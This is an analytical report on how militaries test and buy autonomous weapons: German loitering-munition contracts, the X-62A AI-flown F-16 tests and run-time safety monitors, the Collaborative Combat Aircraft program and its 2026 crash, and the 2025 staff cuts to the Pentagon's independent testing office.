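The best evidence for Helsing's approach comes from the unit's senior sergeant, Oleksandr Karpyuk. He said the HF-1 also did badly at first, but the company responded to complaints, and the drone has since hit more than 50% of its targets around Pokrovsk. The HX-2 may improve in the same way. Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment, and it did not answer a question about their current hit rate.

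### What the German contracts require

In February 2026 the budget committee of the German parliament approved contracts worth €268 million each for Helsing and Stark. Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* puts the first orders at 4,300 HX-2s and 2,200 Virtus drones. The contracts could have grown to €1.46 billion for Helsing and €2.86 billion for Stark, but the committee capped purchases at €1 billion per company and required a new vote before the ministry could spend more. Rheinmetall received a similar deal in April for its FV-014 drone.

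Each manufacturer first had to show, in its own tests and the army's, that its product was mature enough. According to DefenseMirror's *Rheinmetall Likely to Receive German Army’s Euro 2.4 Billion Loitering Munitions Contract* (2026), the ministry explained when the Rheinmetall deal went through that the government can end the work at milestones set in the contracts. It can also withdraw unilaterally if a company does not pass qualification, the formal proof that the weapon is safe and works as required. STARK (2026) confirms that its delivery of several thousand drones within two years depends on "successful qualification".

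These terms avoid the main weakness of the Sergeant York contract, in which the Army's options to order more guns expired on calendar dates regardless of test results. Under the German contracts, a company that fails the test loses the larger order, and it gains nothing by reaching a certain date with an unproven drone. Having three suppliers also makes the threat to cancel more believable, because the army can drop one and still equip its brigade.

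State testers were involved fairly early. In July 2025, a Helsing executive told journalists that a government technical center was already testing the HX-2 (Fiorenza, *Bundeswehr is procuring HX-2 loitering munition, Helsing confirms*). Such centers belong to the procurement office, so they are independent of the companies but not of the buyer.

In 2026 both drones passed tests with live warheads at the government range in Meppen. Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026) dates the Virtus test to late August and the HX-2 test to mid-November. According to a procurement office text in CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026), the drones had to hit set targets reliably and the warheads had to detonate properly. The office did not give the number of shots or the hit rate, or mention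 jamming. Overall qualification was still under way, and firm orders covered only the drones needed for it. Parliament's condition was therefore still holding back mass purchases nine months after the vote.

There is still pressure to move quickly. The procurement office planned first deliveries for training before the end of 2026, and the brigade in Lithuania is to be fully operational by the end of 2027. Development, testing and preparation for use run partly in parallel, which saves time, but the army may train on a version that later changes. If all three drones had the same trouble with jamming, having three suppliers would not help, and the army would have to either miss its deadline or accept drones that had not passed the test.

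Germany's conditions also apply only to Germany. On December 4, hartpunkt's *Dänische Aufklärungstruppe führt Loitering-Munition-System Virtus ein* (2026) reported that soldiers of a Danish reconnaissance regiment had finished training as Virtus operators. Denmark may have done enough tests of its own, but a company with several customers can earn money from those that buy quickly while it is still working to meet a stricter customer's requirements.

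### Whether combat can replace testing

Combat in Ukraine exposed faults that testers had missed or had not looked for on ranges. Russian forces jam the link between drones and operators and constantly change their methods, which few ranges can reproduce. Ukrainian soldiers assembled the drones outdoors, under threat from Russian drones, and complained about how long it took. A clumsy touch screen that would only annoy testers on a range is dangerous at the front. This evidence is especially relevant to Germany, whose brigade in Lithuania is there to deter Russia. It would be less relevant to a war in the Pacific, with longer distances, targets at sea and Chinese jamming.

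A failure rate is much harder to measure in combat, because crews count in different ways and drones that never reach a target are easy to leave out. In the invented example below, 100 drones produce 36 hits.

| Drones counted | Number | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| All those taken to the launch site | 100 | 36% |
| Those that took off | 80 | 45% |
| Those that arrived with a working radio link | 60 | 60% |
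| Those whose operator confirmed a target | 40 | 90% |

All four rates are legitimate, and a company can advertise the last while its critics quote the first. This may explain part of the difference between the German test results and the Ukrainian reports, although neither side has published how it counted. WELT's figures for one unit are similarly hard to interpret. About 40% of missions ended in hits or near misses, almost 20% in crashes at launch or losses to jamming and defects, and about 15% in shootdowns or tracking failures, which leaves roughly a quarter unexplained.

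The evidence from the front is also selective. The crew that DW followed chose a day with good weather. A crew can show a reporter video of a hit, but may have no footage to show if a drone loses its link over occupied territory. The soldiers did not disclose several of the HX-2's shortcomings, and they told Helsing about problems in a private chat. This gets them repairs sooner and denies Russia useful information, but other buyers must rely on Helsing for the history of the faults.

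Harm to civilians is the hardest thing to measure in combat. If a drone mistakes a farm truck for a military one dozens of kilometers behind Russian lines, its crew may record a hit, and no investigator can reach the wreck. On a test range, testers can place civilian trucks among the targets and count the errors, which gives legal reviewers the false-positive rate they need.

An operator's approval should catch some of these mistakes as long as the radio link works. Jamming gives manufacturers a reason to let the software choose targets without that approval, and Virtus's designers already intend the drone to seek targets by itself when jammed, according to Jalopnik. It would then attack with no operator to check the target and nobody able to watch what it did. Ukraine's experience with operators approving each target would be poor evidence of how often such a drone attacked the wrong one.

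A buyer could learn more from combat if the purchase contract required a record of every drone that soldiers unpack, including those that never take off. Germany was well placed to ask for this because it was paying for Ukraine's drones as well as its own. Ukraine would have to agree, and the records would need protection from Russia. Testers could use the records to choose trials that repeat the failures soldiers had seen, though they would still need trials against civilian vehicles.

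## Combat aircraft flown by software: the X-62A and the Collaborative Combat Aircraft

Unlike a loitering munition, which flies into its target, a pilotless fighter has to fly back through airspace it shares with crewed aircraft. In June 2026 the US Air Force ordered such fighters into production under its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) program. Anduril builds one model, and General Atomics, an established maker of military drones, builds the other. The best public evidence on how to test software that flies a fighter comes from the X-62A, a modified F-16 that machine-learning programs flew in 2022 and 2023.

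In machine learning, developers give a program many examples, or let it practice, and correct its mistakes, rather than writing out the procedure it should follow. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that a model for recognizing images can have hundreds of millions of parameters, numbers that generally have no straightforward meaning. Testers therefore learn little by reading them. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make a series of choices in a changing environment, where no single choice has a known right answer, which makes the method a natural fit for dogfighting.

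### How testers flew learned software on a real fighter

The X-62A belongs to the Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Its computers can make it handle like other aircraft, so it is useful for testing new flight controls. In a program called Air Combat Evolution, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA paid for software agents that first fought each other in simulated F-16s. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the agents moved from simulation to the X-62A in less than three years and first flew it in early December 2022.

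Agents start in simulation, where they can learn from crashes without damaging an aircraft. But an agent can also learn to exploit errors in the simulator, so engineers need to know how closely it matches the aircraft. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes one model of the X-62A. Engineers used flight-test data to fit a simple set of equations with time delays to each flight condition, then joined the sets together. Testers can then give the same commands to the model and the jet. If the jet rolls later than the model predicted, they have to correct the model or retrain the agent.

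The program made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and its engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in that time, according to DefenseScoop (2024). They sometimes loaded new software while the jet was in the air. The agents began with defensive maneuvers. According to the U.S. Air Force, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 in September 2023, and the two aircraft eventually flew at each other nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour.

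Pilots sat in the X-62A with a switch to turn the AI agents off. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that they never had to use it for safety. The program's leaders would not say how often the software beat the human pilot. They told Defense News that the purpose was to show that such agents could be tested safely (*US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet*, 2024). The public result therefore concerns the safety of the tests and gives little evidence of how well the agents fight.

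The 21 flights are limited evidence even of safety. The engineers changed an average of about 4,800 lines of code per flight, so the flights did not all test the same software. In 2024 Colonel James Valpiani, the commander of the test pilot school, told Breaking Defense that there was still no way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

A hazard analysis for a different flight experiment shows how many precautions such a test needs. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines a plan for a neural network, a common type of learned program, to fly an aircraft as another's wingman. A human pilot would fly into and out of the test range. The team would plan every scenario in advance, try it in simulation, and keep the aircraft far enough apart for a pilot to recover if something went wrong. The study describes these steps as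 a subset of what an operational system would need. A CCA in combat flies without a planned scenario or a safety pilot aboard.

### A monitor that can overrule the software

A safety pilot is a slow safeguard when there is a second or less to react. Engineers can add a run-time monitor, a simpler program that tracks the learned software and overrides it when it is about to break a limit. The limit might be a minimum altitude, a minimum distance from another aircraft, or a geofence (a boundary the aircraft must not cross).

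The monitor in the 2024 paper keeps a backup maneuver ready, such as a turn away from the boundary. Many times a second, it calculates where the aircraft would go if the backup took over immediately. If that path stays within the limits and ends somewhere safe, the learned software keeps control. As the margin shrinks, the monitor changes the software's commands before the aircraft reaches the limit. The paper describes simulation tests of the monitor on a neural network that had learned to fly the X-62A by reinforcement learning. The aircraft stayed within its limits after the monitor's settings were tuned.

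A monitor called Guardrails later flew on the real X-62A. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the monitor completed all 14 test points in a week of flights. A human pilot flew the jet and in some tests deliberately tried to break the limits. This was a demanding trial, since a test pilot knows how to look for weaknesses, but the flights did not include a learned agent, which may issue commands that no pilot would think of.

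The monitor also makes frequent updates easier to manage. Engineers can test a small, stable monitor thoroughly and keep it unchanged while they retrain the agent every week, so retraining doesn't invalidate the monitor's test results. However, the monitor's guarantees hold only to the extent that its model of the aircraft is accurate. If it has the wrong weight for the aircraft, for example, it will predict the wrong path.

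### What carries over to choosing targets

These methods work well for flying because engineers can state the limits as numbers and check them with instruments, as with a minimum altitude of 5,000 feet. A serious software mistake is obvious within seconds, and there is usually a safe maneuver to fall back on.

No instrument measures whether a truck is civilian, so a monitor checking the software's choice of target would have to recognize targets itself, and could share the software's faults. Targeting mistakes may also go unnoticed, because a missile that hits the wrong aircraft looks like a success on the screen. Human supervision is less useful for targeting than for flying. The X-62A's safety pilot could feel the jet move and look out of the window, while an operator who approves a target on a display may have only the information the software provides, as the Patriot crews did in 2003.

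Part of the method does carry over to weapons. A monitor can stop a weapon from firing outside a set area, after a set time, or without a signal that an operator has consented. Directive 3000.09 calls for designers to respect these limits, and testers can try to break them as the test pilot tried to break Guardrails. Holding fire is also a natural backup, although it may leave friendly aircraft undefended.

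Simulations predict how a jet will fly better than they predict how an enemy will behave. The laws of flight are the same over California and the Pacific, so a model of the jet that is accurate in one place will mostly be accurate in the other, but a simulated enemy is only a guess at what a real one will do. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, points out that the X-62A tests did not include real-world sensors, enemy interference, uncooperative opponents, or any mission other than air-to-air combat. The agents learned to maneuver against an opponent without having to find and identify one.

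### Training data, deception and retraining

Learned software tends to work best on cases like those it trained on, but combat also presents unfamiliar ones. An enemy may fly a new type of aircraft, or weather and smoke may change how a familiar one looks. Engineers call such a gradual change "concept drift". A later research program called AIR plans to study concept drift in air combat, along with agents that can see only part of the battle.

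An enemy can also create unfamiliar cases on purpose, with decoys, jamming or altered markings. Testers can imitate known tricks, but finding new ones is easier with access to the model itself, because a computer can then search for small changes in its input that cause errors. Access therefore matters more than it does for ordinary software. An enemy who recovers the computer from a crashed drone might be able to inspect the model directly, even if the government's own testers had not.

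When a programmer changes ordinary code, testers can see which lines changed, but retraining a model can alter every parameter at once. A model that has learned to recognize a new decoy may therefore have become worse at something it used to do well.

Suppose testers keep 1,000 recorded scenes (the figures are invented), of which the old version identifies 950 correctly and the retrained version 960. The new version might have corrected 40 of the old mistakes and made 30 new ones. If all 30 were airliners seen from below, the update would be more dangerous than the version it replaced, despite its higher score. A regression test for learned software therefore has to compare individual cases as well as totals.

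### The Pentagon's guidance on testing AI

A study the National Academies completed for the Air Force in 2023 recommended putting a senior officer or civilian in charge of testing AI-enabled systems. Guidance for the whole Pentagon followed over the next two years.

The most important document is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which DOT&E's director signed in December 2024. It covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, however they are acquired. Its main practical rule requires four sets of data. Developers train a model on the first, tune it on the second, and share the third with the testers so that both sides measure the same thing. The testers keep the fourth, which the developers never see. This independent set must share no examples with the others, include unfamiliar cases, and allow for erroneous inputs, and it is supposed to grow over time.

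The independent data set avoids the problem seen in the legal reviews, where a company reported a low error rate on its own images. Testers can use the set without the company's permission or access to the code. But someone has to collect and label the data, and an operationally realistic set for air combat would need recordings of aircraft that the United States may rarely see up close.

The manual also requires testers to evaluate the model inside the complete weapon. Engineers often compress a model to fit the computer on an aircraft, which can change how the model behaves. Training also involves chance, so two runs on the same data may produce different models, and testing one does not show how the other will behave.

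The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known right answers, and leaves a large gap by excluding reinforcement learning and generative AI. DOT&E planned to add both when test methods had matured. The manual mostly covers target recognition, but not an agent that learned to fight by reinforcement learning, like the network in the X-62A simulation. Other Pentagon rules still require a test of such a weapon, but they give testers less help in designing one.

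The guidebook of February 2025 is for government teams that run developmental tests. It says that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components, because their outputs are hard to predict and small changes in the input can alter them. It recommends involving testers from the start of development and using formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about what a system can do. It also describes run-time monitors, and it leaves a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later editions. In September the Department of Defense (2025) issued a companion guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems.

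CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center, explains in a presentation that instructions and manuals set out what programs must do, while guidebooks explain how. GAO notes that test guidance is generally not binding. A program office short of time can therefore skip most of the advice in the guidebooks without breaking a rule.

The think tank CNAS (2025) also wanted the Pentagon to revise its test safety rules, because a crash of an uncrewed aircraft endangers fewer people than a crash with a pilot aboard. The argument is sound for an empty range, where revised rules would let testers try riskier maneuvers. It is weaker where people work close to the machine, as the towboat captain did in Channel Islands Harbor.

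### GAO's audit of test policy

Software that changes every few weeks needs tests that keep up with it. In its December 2025 audit of weapons testing, GAO checked whether the Pentagon's policies allowed for that by comparing them with four practices it had found at leading companies: involving testers in early decisions, testing in repeated cycles, using digital twins, and getting continual feedback from users. A digital twin is a detailed computer model that engineers keep in step with the real product.

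The policies reflected some of these practices for software programs and urgent purchases, but mostly did not for major programs and the middle tier, where the Pentagon spends most of its weapons money. GAO also examined eight weapon programs and found no evidence that they had used the practices. Officials from nearly half of the programs said they had not asked testers for advice when they wrote the acquisition strategy, the plan that determines what the contract will require.

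This omission matters most for access to data. Air Force testers depend on the program office to obtain the contractor's data and models through the contract. They told GAO that getting this material had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation. Army testers also had to go through the program manager. Navy testers said that program managers had no incentive to contact them early, and that many delayed testing while dealing with other problems.

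GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon agreed with seven and partly agreed with five. The Navy rejected one, on written agreements for user feedback, because it considered its existing policy sufficient. The Navy and other Pentagon officials objected that GAO had unfairly blamed testing for delays. GAO replied that it had not meant to and clarified that the delays had several causes, including technical problems that programs discovered late.

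GAO's audit makes a strong case that testers arrive too late, but it gives less attention to what might happen when they arrive early. After two years beside the developers, a tester may know the software far better but may also find it harder to give it a failing grade. The independent data set in DOT&E's manual is one way to combine that knowledge with independence, since testers can help from the beginning and still keep the final test data secret from the developers. GAO's model companies also sell mainly to customers who want their products to work, while a weapon has to face people who are trying to make it fail.

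### The CCA's first flights and an undisclosed engine problem

The Air Force gave General Atomics and Anduril contracts for Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) prototypes in April 2024. The aircraft are meant to fly with crewed fighters, take directions from the fighters' pilots, and carry extra missiles. General Atomics built the YFQ-42A, and Anduril built the YFQ-44A, also known as Fury. Rosenberg (2025) reports in *YFQ-42 and YFQ-44 Collaborative Combat Aircraft prototypes enter ground testing* that both began ground testing in the spring of 2025, when the companies expected to fly them that summer.

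General Atomics flew its aircraft in August, but Anduril did not fly its own until October 31. The Wall Street Journal reported in November that the engine of Anduril's aircraft had suffered damage in a ground test and that the company had not disclosed it. When reporters asked about the timing in September, Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, cited the rigors of the Air Force's ground tests and the fact that the service had only one of the company's aircraft. He said his engineers would have flown months earlier. Executives added that they were taking time over the software so that the aircraft could fly semi-autonomously from the start.

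The YFQ-44A flew semi-autonomously on its first flight, 556 days after Anduril began the design, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril’s CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously*. So the explanation about software was at least partly true, and nobody has shown how much of the delay the engine caused. But a company awaiting a production decision had an obvious reason to keep quiet about the engine. The Air Force probably knew about it, since it was involved in the ground tests, but the public and perhaps some investors did not.

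### The crash of April 2026

On April 6, 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff from an airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributed the crash to an autopilot that had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and center of gravity.

The company's president, David Alexander, gave more detail in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026). The company's standard autopilot, for slow, long-endurance drones, had flown almost 700,000 sorties. The CCA needed one that could make sharp turns without overstressing the aircraft, and this new autopilot had flown only about 43 times. This sort of autopilot uses a mathematical model of the aircraft to calculate the commands that should produce a desired movement. If the model has the wrong weight or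 balance, the commands will be wrong.

By the arithmetic in the first section, even 43 flights without a crash would have shown only that the crash rate was below about 7%. The fault is therefore the kind that early flights are meant to reveal. It also had nothing to do with learned software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) explains that the autopilot is part of the flight software, which handles basic flying. Separate mission software, the "AI pilot", selects maneuvers and sends commands to the flight software.

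Alexander described the schedule pressure from the buyer: "The customer says move quick, and we're moving quick." He did not say that haste had caused the fault or that the company had skipped a test.

Flights resumed on May 21, after a safety review and a change to the software. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversaw the program for the Air Force, said the episode "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", according to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*. He had a point, as did the defenders of the drone-boat trials. But officials would also have claimed success if nothing had crashed, so the crash is weak evidence for the approach. Taking risks in testing reduces risk in combat only if the program finishes the tests and corrects the faults before the aircraft go to war.

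### What the Air Force knew when it ordered production

On June 17, 2026, the Air Force gave both companies contracts for further development and production, four months earlier than planned. The YFQ-42A had resumed flying 27 days before.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | The YFQ-44A is carrying inert missiles in flight; the YFQ-42A has yet to start |
| April 2026 | A YFQ-42A crashes; ordinary airmen fly the YFQ-44A in an exercise |
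| May 21, 2026 | The YFQ-42A resumes flying |
| **June 17, 2026** | **Production contracts for both aircraft** |
| July 2026 | The YFQ-44A fires a live missile for the first time |
| By December 1, 2026 | The YFQ-42A fires a live missile for the first time |
| Summer 2027 | Planned choice of the main supplier of mission software |

The Air Force ordered both aircraft before either had fired a missile. In July, weeks after the award, TWZ's *YFQ-44A Fury fighter drone has fired its first AIM-120 AMRAAM missile* (2026) noted that the YFQ-42A had not yet been seen carrying a weapon, live or inert, though it may have done so out of public view. The Air Force had also not chosen the software that would direct either aircraft in combat, and it has published no operational test results.

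The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* describes both aircraft as meeting "rigorous mission requirements" and ready for full-scale manufacturing. Helfrich gave a narrower reason for the awards in Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* (2026), saying that the two companies had shown they could meet the service's cost and schedule requirements. He added that the production aircraft keep the same basic designs but have "evolved" to meet operational needs. Some of the evidence from the prototypes may therefore need rechecking.

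The decision is easier to defend than it looks from the table. Testers need aircraft, and Anduril's first deliveries will go to further testing. The Air Force can install new software later, and it kept two suppliers, so a serious fault in one airframe would not stop the whole program. If the program legally counts as a major one, it also can't go beyond low-rate production until operational testing is complete. But the Air Force is buying aircraft before testing is finished, a practice known as concurrency, and a structural fault found in 2027 would mean repairs to every aircraft already built. *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the first Fury from Anduril's Ohio factory had left the production line by the end of July.

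The Air Force has also expanded its plans. In June it wanted more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. By September it wanted at least 500 by 2032, according to *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026). With a larger order, each early test is more valuable to the Air Force, and the companies stand to lose more from bad news.

### Missiles fired at targets that were not there

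In the July test, the YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, at a "digital target" over the Mojave Desert, with no physical aircraft to hit. The YFQ-42A also fired at a digital target, from its internal weapons bay (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons*). Such a shot shows that the missile leaves the aircraft safely and that the operator's command reaches it, but not whether the system can find a real aircraft or tell an enemy from a friend.

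Australia had gone further with a comparable aircraft. In December 2025 an MQ-28A Ghost Bat fired an AIM-120 and destroyed a target drone, according to Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot at Woomera* (2025). One hit in a planned trial is also weak evidence, but the trial did involve an airborne target to detect and follow. Starting with a digital target is a reasonable and cheaper first step if tests against real ones follow.

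Official statements about who controls the CCA's weapons are hard to reconcile. The U.S. Air Force says in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that the aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that a human operator makes every decision to release one. In the same announcement, General Dale White said the aircraft could carry out the weapon sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

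Both statements fit a semi-autonomous weapon if the pilot picks a particular enemy aircraft and the software only times and fires the shot. If the parameters describe an area of sky and a type of aircraft, the software is selecting the targets, and Directive 3000.09 would normally require the senior review. Testers need to know which arrangement is meant, because the pilot has a chance to catch the software's mistakes only when approving each target.

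### Separate suppliers for the aircraft and the software

The Air Force buys the CCA's mission software separately from the aircraft. In June it made six companies eligible to compete for software work over six years. It chose three of them, Anduril, Shield AI and RTX's Collins Aerospace, for the first of two six-month rounds of development, based on their ability to meet an "aggressive" schedule at an affordable price. It plans to pick a main supplier by the summer of 2027.

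The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture is a set of technical rules for how mission software and aircraft must connect. The government owns the rules and every supplier has to follow them, so in principle the Air Force can move one company's software to another company's aircraft, or replace a supplier that performs badly.

The arrangement lets testers put three companies' software through the same scenarios and compare the results. They can also send false sensor readings through the interface to see how the software reacts, and record the orders it gives to the aircraft. A supplier that can lose the work to five others also has less power to refuse a difficult test.

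But owning the interface does not mean owning the software that connects to it. The interface lets testers see what goes into the software and what comes out, but not the training data, the code, or the faults that the company's engineers have already found. The Air Force's announcement of the contracts does not mention whether testers will have access to any of these. The costs are classified, and the contracts are not public.

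The Pentagon generally gets broad rights to software when it pays for development and narrower rights when a company pays. This puts companies like Anduril in a stronger position to withhold code they paid to develop. They have legitimate reasons to do so, since rivals could benefit from the code, and Anduril and General Atomics belong to the same pool of software suppliers. The Air Force is buying licenses to use the mission software, and a license to use a program does not normally include a right to inspect it.

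The division between companies that develop AI and government teams that test it also limits which test methods the teams can use. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), published in the journal of a professional association for testers, argues that this division makes many of the methods researchers have invented inadequate for Pentagon programs. For example, testers who cannot see a model's parameters cannot use a method that searches them for weaknesses.

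Buying aircraft and software from separate suppliers also adds testing work. Two aircraft and three software packages make six combinations, and a fault may appear in only one of them. If each package changed every month, testers would face 72 new combinations a year. The hulls and software of the 2025 drone boats also came from separate suppliers, and some of the boats' failures occurred in the connection between the two. The common interface should reduce such faults, but testers still have to look for them.

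The payment terms may improve what suppliers deliver. The Air Force will pay the full license fee only if the software gives its users a combat capability they want, which it will judge partly from operators' feedback. Suppliers therefore have a reason to fix whatever annoys operators in an exercise. They have less reason to look for a fault that appears once in a thousand flights, because operators probably won't encounter it before the Air Force sets the fee. This is an inference from the published terms, and the Air Force may have added other terms that address rare faults.

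The Air Force has the most bargaining power while three companies are still competing for the same award. It could make access to training records and known faults a condition of the second round, and score all three companies on an independent data set. If it waits to ask for access until it has chosen a supplier, it may face the kind of negotiation that Air Force testers described to GAO, in which getting a contractor's data took an extra year, about as long as the whole software competition is due to last.

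## The 2025 cuts to the Pentagon's independent testing office

DOT&E oversees the operational testing of the Air Force's pilotless fighters. On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel, arguing that some of its work was redundant. Officials who spoke anonymously to reporters suggested that the office's recent decision to oversee Golden Dome, President Donald Trump's planned missile defense system, was another motive. By January 2026, the office had only about half as many civilian positions as in spring 2025.

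### What the memorandum ordered

The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) directed DOT&E to stop any work that was redundant or not required by law. Civilians who lost their positions would get layoff notices within seven days, and the office's senior executives went on leave immediately. Hegseth put Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, in charge.

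The memorandum also ended all support from contractor personnel within a week. These contractors, none of whom were employed by weapons makers, included analysts from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit research organization that also managed the Pentagon's raw test data. DOT&E could ask for contractors again after 60 days, subject to review by the Deputy Secretary of Defense.

Hegseth promised savings of more than $300 million a year, but the memorandum gives no calculation. Eliminating the 59 civilian positions lost by June would have saved only about $15 million a year if each had cost $250,000 (an assumed figure). The rest would have to come from contractor support and other spending, so the savings depend on the office not paying later for the analysis it gave up. The estimate also appears to leave out the cost of repairing faults that a smaller office might miss.

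The redundancy argument has some substance, because the services' own agencies run the tests that DOT&E oversees. *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (Defense One, 2025) reports that former officials said the cuts might reduce the quality of DOT&E's second opinions but might not affect safety.

But a second evaluator has to repeat some of the first one's work. In 1985 DOT&E judged the Sergeant York gun inadequate from the same data that the Army's test agency had used to pass it. Some problems also involve more than one service, as the friend-or-foe failures of 2003 did, and no single service's testers are well placed to deal with them.

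### How much capacity the office lost

From January to June 2026, GAO examined the reorganization. Its auditors compared staffing records from before and after the memorandum, interviewed officials from DOT&E and two other Pentagon offices, and reviewed documents from IDA. Much of the evidence about the reorganization's effects came from DOT&E's action officers, who assess individual weapons. They know the work best, but they have an interest in showing that their office needs more people.

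GAO published these figures for civilian positions:

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

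Press reports give other starting totals, partly because they count different things. *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (Defense News, 2025) gives a total of 94 people, including military staff and 82 civilians. Military Times (2026) gives 126 authorized civilian positions, a figure also from GAO's review. It may include positions that had been vacant or that belonged to no unit, but GAO's published text does not explain the difference from 89. A former chief scientist of the office told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the cuts affected "maybe 250 testers" (*Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*), which probably includes contractors. GAO's table is the most useful of these counts because it shows which units lost the most and how far each recovered.

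The land warfare unit, which had the most positions before the cuts, had recovered the least by January. The air warfare unit, the one most likely to assess pilotless fighters, had fewer than half its earlier positions.

The workload per person also rose. In May 2025 the four warfare units had 62 positions for 251 programs, or about 4 programs per position. In June they had 17 positions for the same list, or about 15 per position. By January 2026 the office had shortened its list to 173 programs and the units had 28 positions, or about 6 programs per position. This rough measure leaves out military staff and counts a rifle cartridge the same as a bomber, but it suggests that the shorter list made up for only part of the staff losses.

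Action officers told GAO that they had taken on more programs, some in fields they did not know well. *Military Times* reports that they pointed to gaps in expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. Jamming caused many of the drone failures in Ukraine, so a tester who does not understand it may approve a trial that is far too easy. When IDA's contract was stopped, the remaining staff also lost access to test data for about two months, just as they were taking over their former colleagues' programs. Cuts to secure workspaces made classified programs harder to oversee.

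The cuts lowered the rank of the office's deputy directors as well as the size of its staff. The deputies had been senior executives, whose standing with the services was roughly equal to a two-star general's. Lower-ranking action officers took over those roles in addition to their own work. They are probably easier for an admiral to ignore when they say a test plan is inadequate.

The dates of DOT&E's reports also suggest a slowdown. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 28 evaluations of individual systems. The office issued 23 of them between October 2024 and May 2025, about three a month, then five in June and July and none in August or September. If reports came out at random at the earlier rate, a four-month period would have five or fewer only about 3% of the time, but their timing depends on when tests finish, and seven of the 28 came out in March alone.

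### Why programs left the oversight list

DOT&E publishes a list of the programs it will oversee. From fiscal 2021 to fiscal 2024, the list had between 237 and 266 programs. The number fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025.

According to *Military Times*, GAO found that some programs were removed because they had finished testing, had been merged into others, or had been canceled by the Pentagon, and others because DOT&E decided that its oversight was no longer necessary. Only this last group clearly raises the question of whether a smaller staff led the office to drop programs it would otherwise have kept.

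Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, wrote a letter objecting to the removals (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). They wrote that the Pentagon sent Warren a list of 251 programs on August 5, 2025, and that two days later DOT&E posted a new list, dated July 31, without 94 of them. In *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, the watchdog group POGO counted 99 removals because it included only programs marked for operational testing. A program can lose that mark and stay on the list for live-fire testing, as the Army's new XM7 rifle did.

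The rifle's removal is more worrying than some of those in the letter. DOT&E had reported that the XM7, fitted with its computerized sight, had a low probability of completing a 72-hour mission without a critical failure. The removal of one missile-warning system that the lawmakers named may have been routine, because the system had already been through its initial operational test and DOT&E had reported on it in March 2025. The lawmakers also complained about the removal of the Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, but it was on DOT&E's list at the end of September, two weeks before they sent the letter.

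GAO concluded that the loss of staff and expertise raises the risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. It identified no confirmed case, but this is not very reassuring after only a year. Major weapons take longer than that to move from testing to combat, and the office that would document the shortfalls is the one that lost staff.

### Autonomous weapons on and off the list

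DOT&E's *Oversight Lists* for September 2024 and September 2025 show how its oversight of the main uncrewed vehicles changed. Many of these vehicles are not weapons, and some may have left the list before Hegseth's order.

| Type | Left the list | Stayed | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface vessels | Large and medium vessels | Mine-clearing vessel | Small vessel |
| Undersea vehicles | Large Displacement vehicle, Razorback, Lionfish, mine-countermeasures vehicle | Extra Large vehicle, Barracuda | None |
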